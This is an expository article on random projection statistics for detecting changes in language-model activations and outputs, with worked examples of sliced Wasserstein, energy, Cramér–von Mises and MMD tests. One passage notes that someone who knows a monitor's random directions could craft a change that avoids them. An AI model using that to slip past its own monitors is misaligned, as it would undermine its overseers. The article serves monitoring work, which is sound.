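# Random projection statistics for detecting changes in a model's activations and outputs

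## What is a random projection statistic, and what can it watch?

A random projection statistic is a number computed from long vectors after a random projection has reduced each to one or a few coordinates. In neural network monitoring, the vectors are the network's internal states or numerical records of its outputs, and the statistic measures how much recent vectors differ from trusted ones. A large value suggests a change in the model, the people using it, or the inputs they send. The reduction is useful because a large language model produces thousands of numbers for every fragment of text it reads, while many classical tools for comparing samples work on one number at a time.

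### Activations and recorded outputs

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds it back. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses "residual stream" for the vector of activations at any point along this pathway. Here, an activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input or one token, and d is its number of coordinates. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines, has 62 layers and d = 5,376. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore produces 62,000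 vectors in that model, or about 333 million numbers.

Nobody monitors all of a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from a single layer in the middle of the model and feeds them to probes, small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. They add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, and the same is true of random projections. A monitor that needs one vector per input can average activations over tokens. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, averages them over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

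How activations are recorded can matter as much as the choice of statistic. The Gemma study discards the activation of the special token that opens every text, because transformers tend to produce abnormally large values there, and a few huge coordinates could dominate any projection. The software used in the probe-transfer study returns normalised outputs for the last layer only. If two windows were recorded under different conventions, the difference between them would look like a large change in the model.

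Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) distinguish this white-box access from grey-box access, where the provider returns token probabilities, and black-box access, where it returns only text. To choose the next token, the model turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them. Some providers disclose the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return between 5 and 20 of these log probabilities.

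When only text is available, an embedding model can convert each response into a vector. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares sets of responses this way and reports the size of the difference and its statistical significance. The approach assumes that distances between embeddings match people's judgements of similarity. If the embedding model ignores some feature of the text, the test will not detect a change in that feature.

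### The two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. In monitoring, one sample is the reference window of n vectors recorded while the operator trusted the system, and the other is the current window of recent vectors. The test computes a statistic that grows as the windows diverge, and it raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate, which is how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and the power, which is the probability that it detects a real change.

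The permutation test sets the threshold from the data. Suppose each window holds four readings, each a single number: 1, 2, 3 and 6 in the reference window, and 4, 7, 8 and 9 in the current one. The means are 3 and 7, a gap of 4. The following steps test whether that gap is large.

1. It pools the eight readings. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "current" are arbitrary, and any other division into two groups of four was equally likely.
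2. It recomputes the gap for each division. There are 70.
3. It counts the divisions with a gap of at least 4. The reference group must then be {1, 2, 3, 6} or {1, 2, 3, 4}, or the complement of one of these, which makes four divisions.
4. It divides: 4/70 is about 0.057. This is the p-value, the share of divisions at least as extreme as the real one.

A monitor with a false positive rate of 5% narrowly misses raising an alarm here. If the readings 4 and 6 had swapped windows, only two divisions would have matched the observed gap, and the p-value of 0.029 would have raised an alarm. With three readings per window there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value of a two-sided test could never fall below 2/20, which is too high to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Real windows allow too many divisions to list, so the test draws hundreds or thousands of random shuffles and counts the original division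 among them.

This works for any statistic and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the readings must be exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that their order carries no information. Tokens from one conversation resemble each other, so shuffling them individually can raise false alarms. Shuffling whole conversations is safer.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a changed case above an unchanged one. If three unchanged cases score 1, 2 and 4 and three changed cases score 3, 5 and 6, the changed case scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. For their log-probability test, Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 comparisons of each original model with itself and 1,000 with each altered variant,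 and computed the AUC from the two sets of scores. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, but an operator must choose one. A test that runs every hour at a 5% false positive rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold.

### Why not compare the full distributions?

The gap between means can miss a change in a distribution, such as widening or splitting in two, that leaves its mean in the same place. The Wasserstein distance takes the whole distribution into account. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. It works well in one dimension, but in many dimensions it needs an impractical amount of data.

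*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) shows that, for distributions on the d-dimensional unit cube, the expected distance between a sample of n points and the distribution that produced it shrinks like n^(-1/2) when d = 1 but only like n^(-1/d) when d is 3 or more. Some distributions attain this slower rate, so no proof can improve it in general. The slowdown is an example of the curse of dimensionality. A million samples reduce the factor from 1 to 0.001 with one coordinate but only to 0.997 with 4,096 coordinates, where halving the error would take 2^4096 times as much data.

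*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives the geometric reason. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a d-dimensional region grows like ε^(-d). Small balls around n sample points therefore miss a substantial part of the distribution, and the probability mass outside them has to move at least ε to reach a sample point. So two windows from an unchanged system are far apart. This doesn't cause false alarms in a permutation test, because the shuffled windows are equally far apart. But the distance no longer indicates how much has changed, and a small drift adds little to it.

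The convergence rate may be better for activations than in the worst case. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates if the vectors cluster near a low-dimensional surface. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a serious competitor to random projections because it compares the full-dimensional data without the slow rate. It is computed from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. MMD belongs to a family of distances for which *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) obtains an error of order n^(-1/2) in any dimension, although the constant in front still depends on d.

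### Projecting onto a random direction

A random direction is a vector θ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Projecting a vector x onto θ means multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, which gives a single number. In two dimensions, with θ = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Projecting every vector in a window gives a one-dimensional distribution, called a slice, and two slices are easy to compare with the tools above. The readings in the permutation example could have been projections of vectors with 4,096 coordinates, and the test would have run the same way.

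A single direction can miss a change. Drift that adds (3, 4) to every vector raises every projection onto θ by 5, but drift of the same length that adds (4, −3) leaves the projections unchanged. Practical statistics therefore use L random directions and combine the results. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the one-dimensional distances, while the max-sliced distance uses the distance along the direction that separates the two samples most. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, traces the sliced approach to 2011 work in computer graphics by Julien Rabin and colleagues and lists two-sample testing among its current uses.

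Slicing makes the rate of estimation independent of dimension, and *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) extends such results to Markov processes, in which successive observations depend on each other. But a good rate of estimation does not guarantee a powerful test, because in thousands of dimensions most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given displacement, which shrinks the signal in each slice.

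### Three monitoring tasks

"Detecting a change" can refer to three different comparisons, and a statistic that suits one may be useless for another.

| Task | What the monitor compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Two sets of vectors | Has the distribution changed over time? |
| Unfamiliar input | One vector and a reference set | Is this input unlike the trusted ones? |
| Altered model | Two vectors that should be equal | Did the expected model process this text? |

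Drift is a property of a population. If the share of programming questions in a model's traffic rises from half to nine-tenths, the distribution has changed even though no single question is unusual. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish population changes from unusual single inputs for image classifiers. They show that single-input detectors that need little compute can miss population changes, even when applied to every item in a window. Conversely, one bizarre input among ten thousand barely changes a window-level statistic.

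A single system can score individual inputs and test for drift using separate methods. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitor for language models that make decisions, scores each input by its distance to the nearest neighbours in a pool of trusted activations. To detect drift, it runs several tests on the stream of decisions, including a windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It uses simulation to set alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

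The designer has some choice over what counts as a sample. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) treat the tokens of a prompt as one sample and the tokens of the response as the other, and use a two-sample test to look for hallucinations. The test can therefore be run on a single conversation.

A verifier with a trusted copy of a model can check for alterations by feeding the same text to the copy and comparing the resulting activations one by one with those that the provider reports. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with randomly projected activations. The vectors rarely match exactly, because computers round when they add and different hardware adds in different orders. But the variety of human language, which is the main source of noise in a drift test, cancels out, so the verifier can detect much smaller discrepancies. Without a trusted copy, the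 verifier has to use a two-sample test, preferably with a fixed set of prompts, because on live traffic a new group of users can set off the same alarm as a new model.

### A shift is not the same as harm

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the distribution of inputs, from real drift, a change in which answer is correct for a given input. A monitor without access to correct answers can detect only virtual drift. For example, if a tax rate changes but users keep asking the same questions, the model's activations and answers stay the same even though the answers are now wrong.

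Faults can also arise after the point where a monitor takes its measurements. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. Sampling happens after the model computes its activations, so a monitor that recorded only activations on users' first messages would have missed the bug. A monitor that recorded the replies might have detected it.

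Conversely, many shifts do no damage. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for tabular classification models on 14 shifts, counting a shift as benign if accuracy fell by no more than about 4.8 percentage points. A detector based on MMD caught most of the harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign ones, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Their own method, designed to respond to harm, did better overall but still raised false alarms on several benign shifts. They argue that some false alarms are unavoidable because accuracy depends on whether inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, while a monitor of internal features responds to movement anywhere.

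Operators still have good reason to investigate an alarm about a shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real conversations with OpenAI models to build 192 pairings in which the training prompts and the test prompts came from different months, user groups or places. Models trained on the mismatched prompts lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons to models trained on prompts like those in the test. The 73% is a loss rate against better-matched models, and the quality of the answers may have fallen by much less. After an alarm, operators can use labelled examples or human review to establish whether the model's answers have become worse.

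## How are projection-based distances calculated?

Most projection-based distances follow the same five steps.

1. Draw L random directions. To draw one, generate d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length.
2. Project every vector in both windows onto each direction, which gives L pairs of slices.
3. Sort the values in each slice.
4. Measure how far apart the two slices in each pair are.
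5. Combine the L measurements, usually by averaging them or taking the largest.

Step 1 uses the normal distribution because the resulting vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Vectors whose entries were drawn uniformly from an interval would point too often towards the corners of a cube. Both windows must be projected onto the same directions, since an unchanged distribution can look very different when projected onto two different directions.

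In a two-dimensional example, the reference window holds the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the current window holds (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), so every point has moved up by 1. Along the direction (1, 0), both windows project to 0, 1 and 2, so the projection doesn't show the change. Along (0, 1), the reference values are all 0 and the current values are all 1. Along (0.6, 0.8), the reference values are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the current values are 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0.

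### Comparing two slices

In one dimension the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula based on quantile functions. The quantile function F⁻¹(q) of a slice gives the value that a fraction q of the readings do not exceed. For two slices with quantile functions F⁻¹ and G⁻¹, the distance of order p satisfies

W_p^p = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − G⁻¹(q)|^p dq.

If the windows are the same size, this amounts to sorting the readings in each window, pairing them by rank, and averaging the p-th powers of the gaps. In the example, every pair is 0.8 apart along (0.6, 0.8), so the order-one distance is 0.8. The distance is 0 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1). A higher order gives more weight to the largest gaps.

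Two older statistics compare distribution functions instead. F(t) is the share of reference readings that are at most t, and G(t) is the same share for the current readings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

KS = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic averages the squared gap over all the readings. With n readings in one window and m in the other, it is

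CvM = nm/(n + m) × ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dH(t),

where H is the distribution function of the pooled readings. In practice, the integral is the mean of the squared gap over the n + m readings.

The Epps–Pulley statistic uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a slice, φ(t), is the average of the complex number exp(itx) over its readings x. Its real part is the average of cos(tx) and its imaginary part is the average of sin(tx). Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, give the statistic as

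EP = n ∫ |φ(t) − φ₀(t)|² w(t) dt,

where φ₀ is the characteristic function of a target distribution and w is a weight that fades as t moves away from zero. They use it to train image models whose projected outputs should follow a standard normal distribution, for which φ₀(t) = exp(−t²/2). A monitor has a reference window instead of a target formula, so it can use the characteristic function of the reference slice as φ₀. The factor n then makes no difference to a permutation test and can be dropped.

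The table gives all four statistics for the example. The Epps–Pulley column omits the factor n and uses the standard normal density as the weight.

| Direction | Wasserstein, order one | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Cramér–von Mises | Epps–Pulley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The statistics differ most in how they respond to large values. If the current points were at height 100 instead of 1, the Wasserstein distance along (0, 1) would rise to 100. Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises would stay at 1 and 0.75 because they depend only on the order of the readings, and Epps–Pulley would level off at 2. So the Wasserstein distance measures how far activations have moved, but a few abnormally large values can dominate it.

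Epps–Pulley also needs no sorting, so it skips step 3. Balestriero and LeCun chose it partly because sorting values spread over several GPUs requires the GPUs to synchronise, whereas averages of cosines and sines from different GPUs are easy to merge. Their code approximates the integral with 17 values of t between −5 and 5. That grid suits projections with a standard deviation of about 1, so a monitor should first divide each slice by the standard deviation of the reference slice.

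### Averages and maxima over directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the one-dimensional distance over all directions θ and takes the p-th root:

SW_p = (E_θ[W_p^p])^(1/p).

In the example, the readings along a direction at angle a to the horizontal shift by |sin a|. The average of |sin a| around the circle is 2/π, so the order-one sliced distance is about 0.64. For order two, the average of sin² a is 1/2, and the distance is its square root, about 0.71.

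There is no such shortcut for activations, so the monitor has to make a Monte Carlo estimate of the average from its L random directions. Nguyen's monograph shows that the typical error of this estimate is at most the standard deviation of W_p^p across directions, divided by √L. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.31 for order one, so the error is about 0.1 with 10 directions and about 0.01 with 1,000. Adding directions doesn't reduce the separate error caused by having only n samples. The Monte Carlo error doesn't raise the false positive rate of a permutation test, which uses the same directions for the original and shuffled windows.

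The max-sliced distance uses the maximum over all directions instead of the average. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (2019) introduced it for training image generators. In the example, it is 1, reached along (0, 1). The largest of L random slices gives only a lower bound, so software usually searches for the direction that maximizes the distance, for instance by taking gradient steps on the sphere, as in *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025).

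### Averaging over every direction exactly

For some statistics, the average over all directions has an exact formula, so it can be calculated without drawing random directions. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2018), in *Robust Multivariate Nonparametric Tests via Projection-Averaging*, derive such a formula for the Cramér–von Mises statistic. They define the squared distance between two distributions as the average, over all directions, of ∫ (F − G)² dH.

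Their derivation uses a fact about angles. If two vectors form an angle A, measured in radians, then both have a negative projection along a fraction 1/2 − A/(2π) of all directions. The fraction is a half if the vectors point the same way, a quarter if they are perpendicular and zero if they are opposite. Expanding (F − G)² produces terms such as the probability that two reference points X₁ and X₂ both project below a current point Y₁. This happens when X₁ − Y₁ and X₂ − Y₁ both have negative projections, so the probability depends only on the angle at Y₁ in the triangle formed by the three points. Provided that the projected distributions are continuous, the squared distance is

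1/3 − E[angle at Y₁ between X₁ and X₂]/(2π) − E[angle at X₁ between Y₁ and Y₂]/(2π).

If nothing has changed, the corners of each triangle are interchangeable, so their expected angles are equal. The three angles add up to π, so each expected angle is π/3 and the formula gives 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. If the windows are very far apart, both angles in the formula shrink towards zero and the squared distance approaches its maximum of 1/3.

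The energy distance is a close relative. It compares the distances between windows with those within them:

E² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are independent reference vectors and Y and Y′ are independent current ones. In the three-point example, the average distance is 1.459 between the windows and 0.889 within each, counting the zero distance from each point to itself, so E² is 1.14. As Kim and colleagues explain, E² also equals a constant that depends on d, multiplied by the average over all directions of ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt. The energy distance is therefore a projection-based distance too, although nobody has to project anything to calculate it.

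The two distances differ only in whether they use dH(t) or dt, but this matters a lot when the data contain extreme values. Kim and colleagues compared tests on windows of 20 vectors, each with 200 coordinates. When the data were normally distributed and the mean shifted, their test and the energy test each detected the change about 66% of the time. They also tried the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. When every coordinate shifted by 5, their test detected the change 84% of the time and the energy test 13%. This result is relevant to activations with a few huge coordinates, although these are less extreme than Cauchy data.

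The exact formula removes the noise introduced by random directions, but it takes longer to calculate with large windows because it uses triples of vectors. Two windows of 1,000 vectors involve about a billion angles. Kim and colleagues also describe a faster version that uses each vector only once, and prove that it is much less sensitive. To detect a distance half as large, the exact formula needs about four times as much data, and the faster version needs at least sixteen times as much.

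### Kernels and random Fourier features

Maximum mean discrepancy has the same structure as the energy distance, with similarities in place of distances. For a kernel k, its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)), where the bandwidth h sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. With h = 1, and again counting each point with itself, the average similarity in the three-point example is 0.633 within each window and 0.384 between the windows. MMD² is therefore 2 × 0.633 − 2 × 0.384, or about 0.50.

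This calculation compares every pair of vectors, so doubling the windows quadruples the work. Random Fourier features avoid the pairwise comparison. A theorem by Bochner expresses any continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, and equals 1 when x = y, as an average of cosines:

k(x, y) = E_ω[cos(ω · (x − y))].

For the Gaussian kernel, the coordinates of ω are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/h. When h = 1, ω is drawn as in step 1 above but keeps its original length. So ω · x is a random projection of x multiplied by a random scale.

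*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2026) describes the resulting procedure. It draws L random vectors ω and, for each one, averages cos(ω · x) and sin(ω · x) separately over each window. It then squares the difference between the two average cosines, does the same for the sines, and adds the results. The average of these sums over the L vectors approximates MMD². In the three-point example, the sum is 0.47 for ω = (0.6, 0.8), 0 for (1, 0) and 0.92 for (0, 1). The average over many random draws approaches the exact value of 0.50.

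Each of these sums is a squared difference between characteristic functions, the same quantity that Epps–Pulley integrates. Epps–Pulley evaluates it at a grid of frequencies along each direction, while random Fourier features use one random frequency per direction. The bandwidth h sets the scale of these random frequencies, which matters in high dimensions. With h = 1 and d = 4,096, ω has a length of about 64. If each coordinate has a spread of about 1, the cosines go through many cycles across the data, so their averages are close to zero in both windows. A bandwidth comparable to the typical distance between vectors prevents this.

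Some projection-based distances are also kernel distances. The energy distance is an MMD for a suitable kernel, and Kim and colleagues prove the same for their projection-averaged distance. Choi and Kim prove that if the approximation uses a fixed number of features, the test misses some changes however large the windows become.

### Sparse projections

A dense random direction has d nonzero coordinates, so projecting one vector onto it takes d multiplications. Sparse random projections set most coordinates to zero. *RAPID* (2026) compresses a network's internal representations with a version by the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas, in which each coordinate is +√3 with probability 1/6, −√3 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise. These values have mean 0 and variance 1, like standard normal numbers, but require two-thirds fewer multiplications on average. Dividing the direction by √d gives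 it a length close to 1.

*OPORP* (2023) describes a more general scheme in which each coordinate is nonzero with probability 1/s. Scaling the nonzero values by √s keeps the variance at 1. According to *Fast k-NN search* (2015), choosing s = √d makes projection about √d times faster with no significant loss of accuracy in the distances between points. With 4,096 coordinates, each direction then uses about 64 of them.

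These very sparse directions can miss a change confined to a few coordinates. If one coordinate out of 4,096 shifts, each direction has a 1 in 64 chance of including it, so 100 directions all miss it 21% of the time. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a construction that reduces this risk. It flips the signs of coordinates at random, multiplies the vector by a Hadamard matrix to spread each coordinate over all the others, and then applies a sparse projection.

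Sparse projections rarely save enough computation in language models to justify the risk. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token. Projecting one activation with 4,096 coordinates onto 100 dense directions adds 409,600, or about 0.005%. Sparse projections make more sense when a monitor covers many layers or runs on weak hardware.

### Time, memory and storage

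The table shows how computing time grows and how many numbers the monitor needs from a reference window to calculate each statistic. The last column assumes n = 1,000 vectors per window, d = 4,096 and L = 100.

| Statistic | Time grows like | Reference numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance in d dimensions | n³ log n | 4.1 million |
| MMD | n²d | 4.1 million |
| Projection-averaged Cramér–von Mises | n²d + n³ | 4.1 million |
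| Sliced Wasserstein distance | L(dn + n log n) | 100,000 |
| Sliced Epps–Pulley with 17 frequencies | Ln(d + 17) | 3,400 |
| MMD with random Fourier features | Ldn | 200 |

Projection accounts for most of the time in the sliced methods because d is much larger than log n. A permutation test that repeated the whole calculation for each shuffle would multiply this time by the number of shuffles. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, avoid this by projecting and sorting the pooled readings once. Shuffling doesn't change the sorted order, so each new statistic takes one pass through the sorted readings. With B shuffles and N vectors in the two windows together, the total time grows as LN(d + log N + B). For the windows in the table, 1,000 shuffles take less time than the projections.

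Later comparisons must use the same directions as the stored reference. Storing 100 directions takes 409,600 numbers, but if the software and hardware stay the same, the monitor can store just the random number generator's seed and regenerate them. If either changes, the same seed may produce different directions, which would make every comparison with the reference meaningless. Balestriero and LeCun's code uses a shared seed to give every GPU the same 256 directions.

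The monitor also needs a summary of each reference slice. A fixed grid of quantiles, such as every fifth percentile, can describe long tails and gaps poorly. *Sliced Wasserstein Sketches with Error Certificates* (Akbari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces each slice with at most M weighted points, whose positions and weights are chosen to minimise the order-two Wasserstein error. For L directions, this takes L(2M − 1) numbers, or 3,100 for 100 directions and 16 points, and comparing two summaries takes time proportional to LM. In tests on documents, three-dimensional shapes and blood-cell measurements, the summaries matched the classification accuracy of the full sliced distance with between 1.5 and more than 3,000 times fewer numbers. Storing the error of each slice's summary, which adds one number per slice, gives a guaranteed limit on how much compression has changed the distance.

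Akbari and colleagues' method needs the whole window at once. *Streaming Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) handles data that arrive continuously by keeping a small buffer for each direction. When the buffer is full, the algorithm sorts it, keeps every other value, doubles their weight and moves them to the next buffer. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 8 become either 1 and 4 or 3 and 8, each counting twice. Memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Nguyen used the method to detect changes in a stream of gesture recordings.

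These summaries are enough to calculate a distance but not to run a permutation test. The test shuffles whole vectors between the windows, so each vector's L projections must move together, and separate summaries of the slices don't show which projections belong to the same vector. A monitor that uses permutation tests must therefore keep the full table of n × L projections. At four bytes per number, the table takes 400 kilobytes for the windows above, compared with 16 megabytes for the original activations. Both sizes are manageable, so the saving matters only with many layers or much larger windows. For a million reference vectors, the projections take 400 megabytes and the activations 16 gigabytes.

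## Will random projections detect every kind of change if given enough data?

With enough data, random projections can detect any change in the distribution of the recorded vectors, except in some constructed cases with very heavy tails. Other choices of projection, such as comparing one coordinate at a time, can miss certain changes however long the monitor runs. The guarantee for random projections does not give the number of samples needed to detect a particular change.

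### The Cramér–Wold theorem

In 1936, Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that two distributions are identical if they have the same slice, or one-dimensional projection, along every direction. *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem* (2016) gives an equivalent version in terms of half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. The share of the slice along θ that falls below t is the share of the vectors on one side of the boundary θ · x = t, so matching every slice means matching the probability of every half-space.

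Characteristic functions give a short proof. For a random vector X, the characteristic function at a point ω is φ(ω) = E[exp(iω · X)]. Any ω can be written as tθ, a length t times a direction θ, and then

φ(tθ) = E[exp(it(θ · X))].

The right-hand side is the characteristic function of the slice along θ, evaluated at t. The slices along all directions θ therefore give φ everywhere, and φ determines the distribution.

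The theorem explains why the sliced Wasserstein distance is zero only when two distributions are equal. The distance is an average of nonnegative numbers, so it can be zero only if the slices agree along almost every direction, meaning all but a set that a random direction has zero probability of hitting. Characteristic functions are continuous, so the slices must also agree along the remaining directions. *Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems* (2008) proves directly that almost all half-spaces are enough to determine a distribution. The same reasoning applies to the energy distance and the projection-averaged Cramér–von Mises distance. But a monitor that draws directions has only L of them, so the choice of directions matters.

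### Coordinate axes can miss a change in correlation

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. They are independent in the reference window but have a correlation of 0.8 in the current window. Each coordinate's own distribution is unchanged, so a monitor that checks the coordinates separately cannot detect the change, however much data it has.

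Along a direction θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the current slice has variance 1 + 1.6θ₁θ₂ and the reference slice has variance 1. The order-two Wasserstein distance between two normal slices with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations.

| Direction | Reference variance | Current variance | Wasserstein, order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.77 | 0.33 |
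| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.80 | 0.34 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The two variances are equal only when θ₁ or θ₂ is zero, so a random direction distinguishes the windows with probability one. Averaging over all directions gives a sliced distance of about 0.31. But along about 8% of directions, the standard deviation changes by less than 5%, so a monitor would need a lot of data to detect the change.

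Adding a diagonal to the two axes would solve the problem in this example. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) generalizes this to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distributions. With d coordinates, a suitable set of (d² + d)/2 fixed directions distinguishes any two members of the family. No smaller set works for normal distributions, because a covariance matrix has (d² + d)/2 free entries. Two coordinates therefore require three directions, and 4,096 coordinates require about 8.4 million.

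No finite set of fixed directions can detect every change in distributions in general. If a monitor uses 100 directions on activations with 4,096 coordinates, a shift perpendicular to all 100 leaves every projection unchanged. Drawing the directions at random protects against any change that doesn't depend on the draw. Someone who knew the directions could still design a change that avoids them, so operators who face an adversary should keep the random seed secret.

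### When one random direction is enough

In 2007, Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford, in *A Sharp Form of the Cramér–Wold Theorem*, examined how many of the projections are really necessary. One of their results uses the moments of the vector's length, m_k = E[‖X‖^k]. Suppose that one of the two distributions has finite moments that satisfy

m₁^(−1) + m₂^(−1/2) + m₃^(−1/3) + … = ∞.

If the two distributions differ, their slices along a single random direction will almost surely differ too. In monitoring, it is enough for the reference distribution to satisfy the condition, so the operator doesn't have to assume anything about the data after a change.

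Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, give a short proof for bounded data:

1. Two different bounded distributions must differ in some moment, such as a mean, a variance or a covariance. Let k be the lowest degree at which this happens.
2. For a direction w, calculate the difference E[(w · X)^k] − E[(w · Y)^k] between the k-th moments of the two slices.
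3. Multiplying out the powers gives a polynomial in the coordinates of w. Its coefficients come from the differences between the moments of degree k, so they are not all zero.
4. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero. Along every other direction, the slices have different moments and are therefore different.

In the correlation example, the lowest degree is k = 2 and the polynomial is −1.6w₁w₂, which is zero only on the axes.

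For unbounded data, the argument works only if the moments still determine the distribution, and the condition ensures that they do. The sum diverges as long as the moments don't grow too fast. If no vector is longer than R, every term is at least 1/R. The terms shrink roughly like 1/√k for normal distributions and like 1/k for exponential tails, and both sums diverge. For a log-normal distribution, the exponential of a normal variable, the terms can shrink like e^(−k/2), which gives a finite sum. A Cauchy distribution has no finite moments. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022) gives a stricter condition that is easier to interpret. Both distributions must have moment generating functions that are finite near the origin, which means their tails shrink at least exponentially.

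Without the moment condition, two different distributions can have identical slices along most directions. One such pair is a density with tails like those of the Cauchy distribution, and the same density plus a small ripple whose Fourier transform is zero outside a narrow cone of directions. The ripple changes the characteristic function only inside the cone, so the slices along all other directions stay the same. If the cone contains 1% of directions, one random direction misses the change 99% of the time, and 100 random directions all miss it 37% of the time. The original density needs heavy tails because the ripple is negative in places and cannot fade exponentially. If the tails were exponentially light, the sum would be negative somewhere and would not be a density. *Estimating axial symmetry using random projections* (2025) notes that a result about symmetry can also fail without the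 same moment condition.

Recorded activations always satisfy the condition, because computers store them in number formats that have a largest value. Random projections can therefore, in principle, detect any change in the distribution of activations given enough data, but abnormally large activations still cause trouble in finite samples. Fraiman and colleagues warn that random projections may preserve the underlying distribution poorly when data have heavy tails or outliers. They also describe the number of projections needed for a reliable result as an open question in many applications.

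### A fixed number of Fourier features

A test is consistent if its power approaches one for any fixed change as the windows grow. The MMD test is not consistent when MMD is approximated with a fixed number of random Fourier features. Choi and Kim show that, for any small ε, there are pairs of different distributions for which the test's limiting power is at most its false positive rate plus ε.

Each feature uses a single frequency, and two different characteristic functions can be equal over a range of frequencies. In a classic one-dimensional example, one distribution has the density (1 − cos x)/(πx²), and the other takes the value 0 half of the time and odd multiples of π otherwise. Their characteristic functions both equal 1 − |t| for t between −1 and 1, and differ only outside that range.

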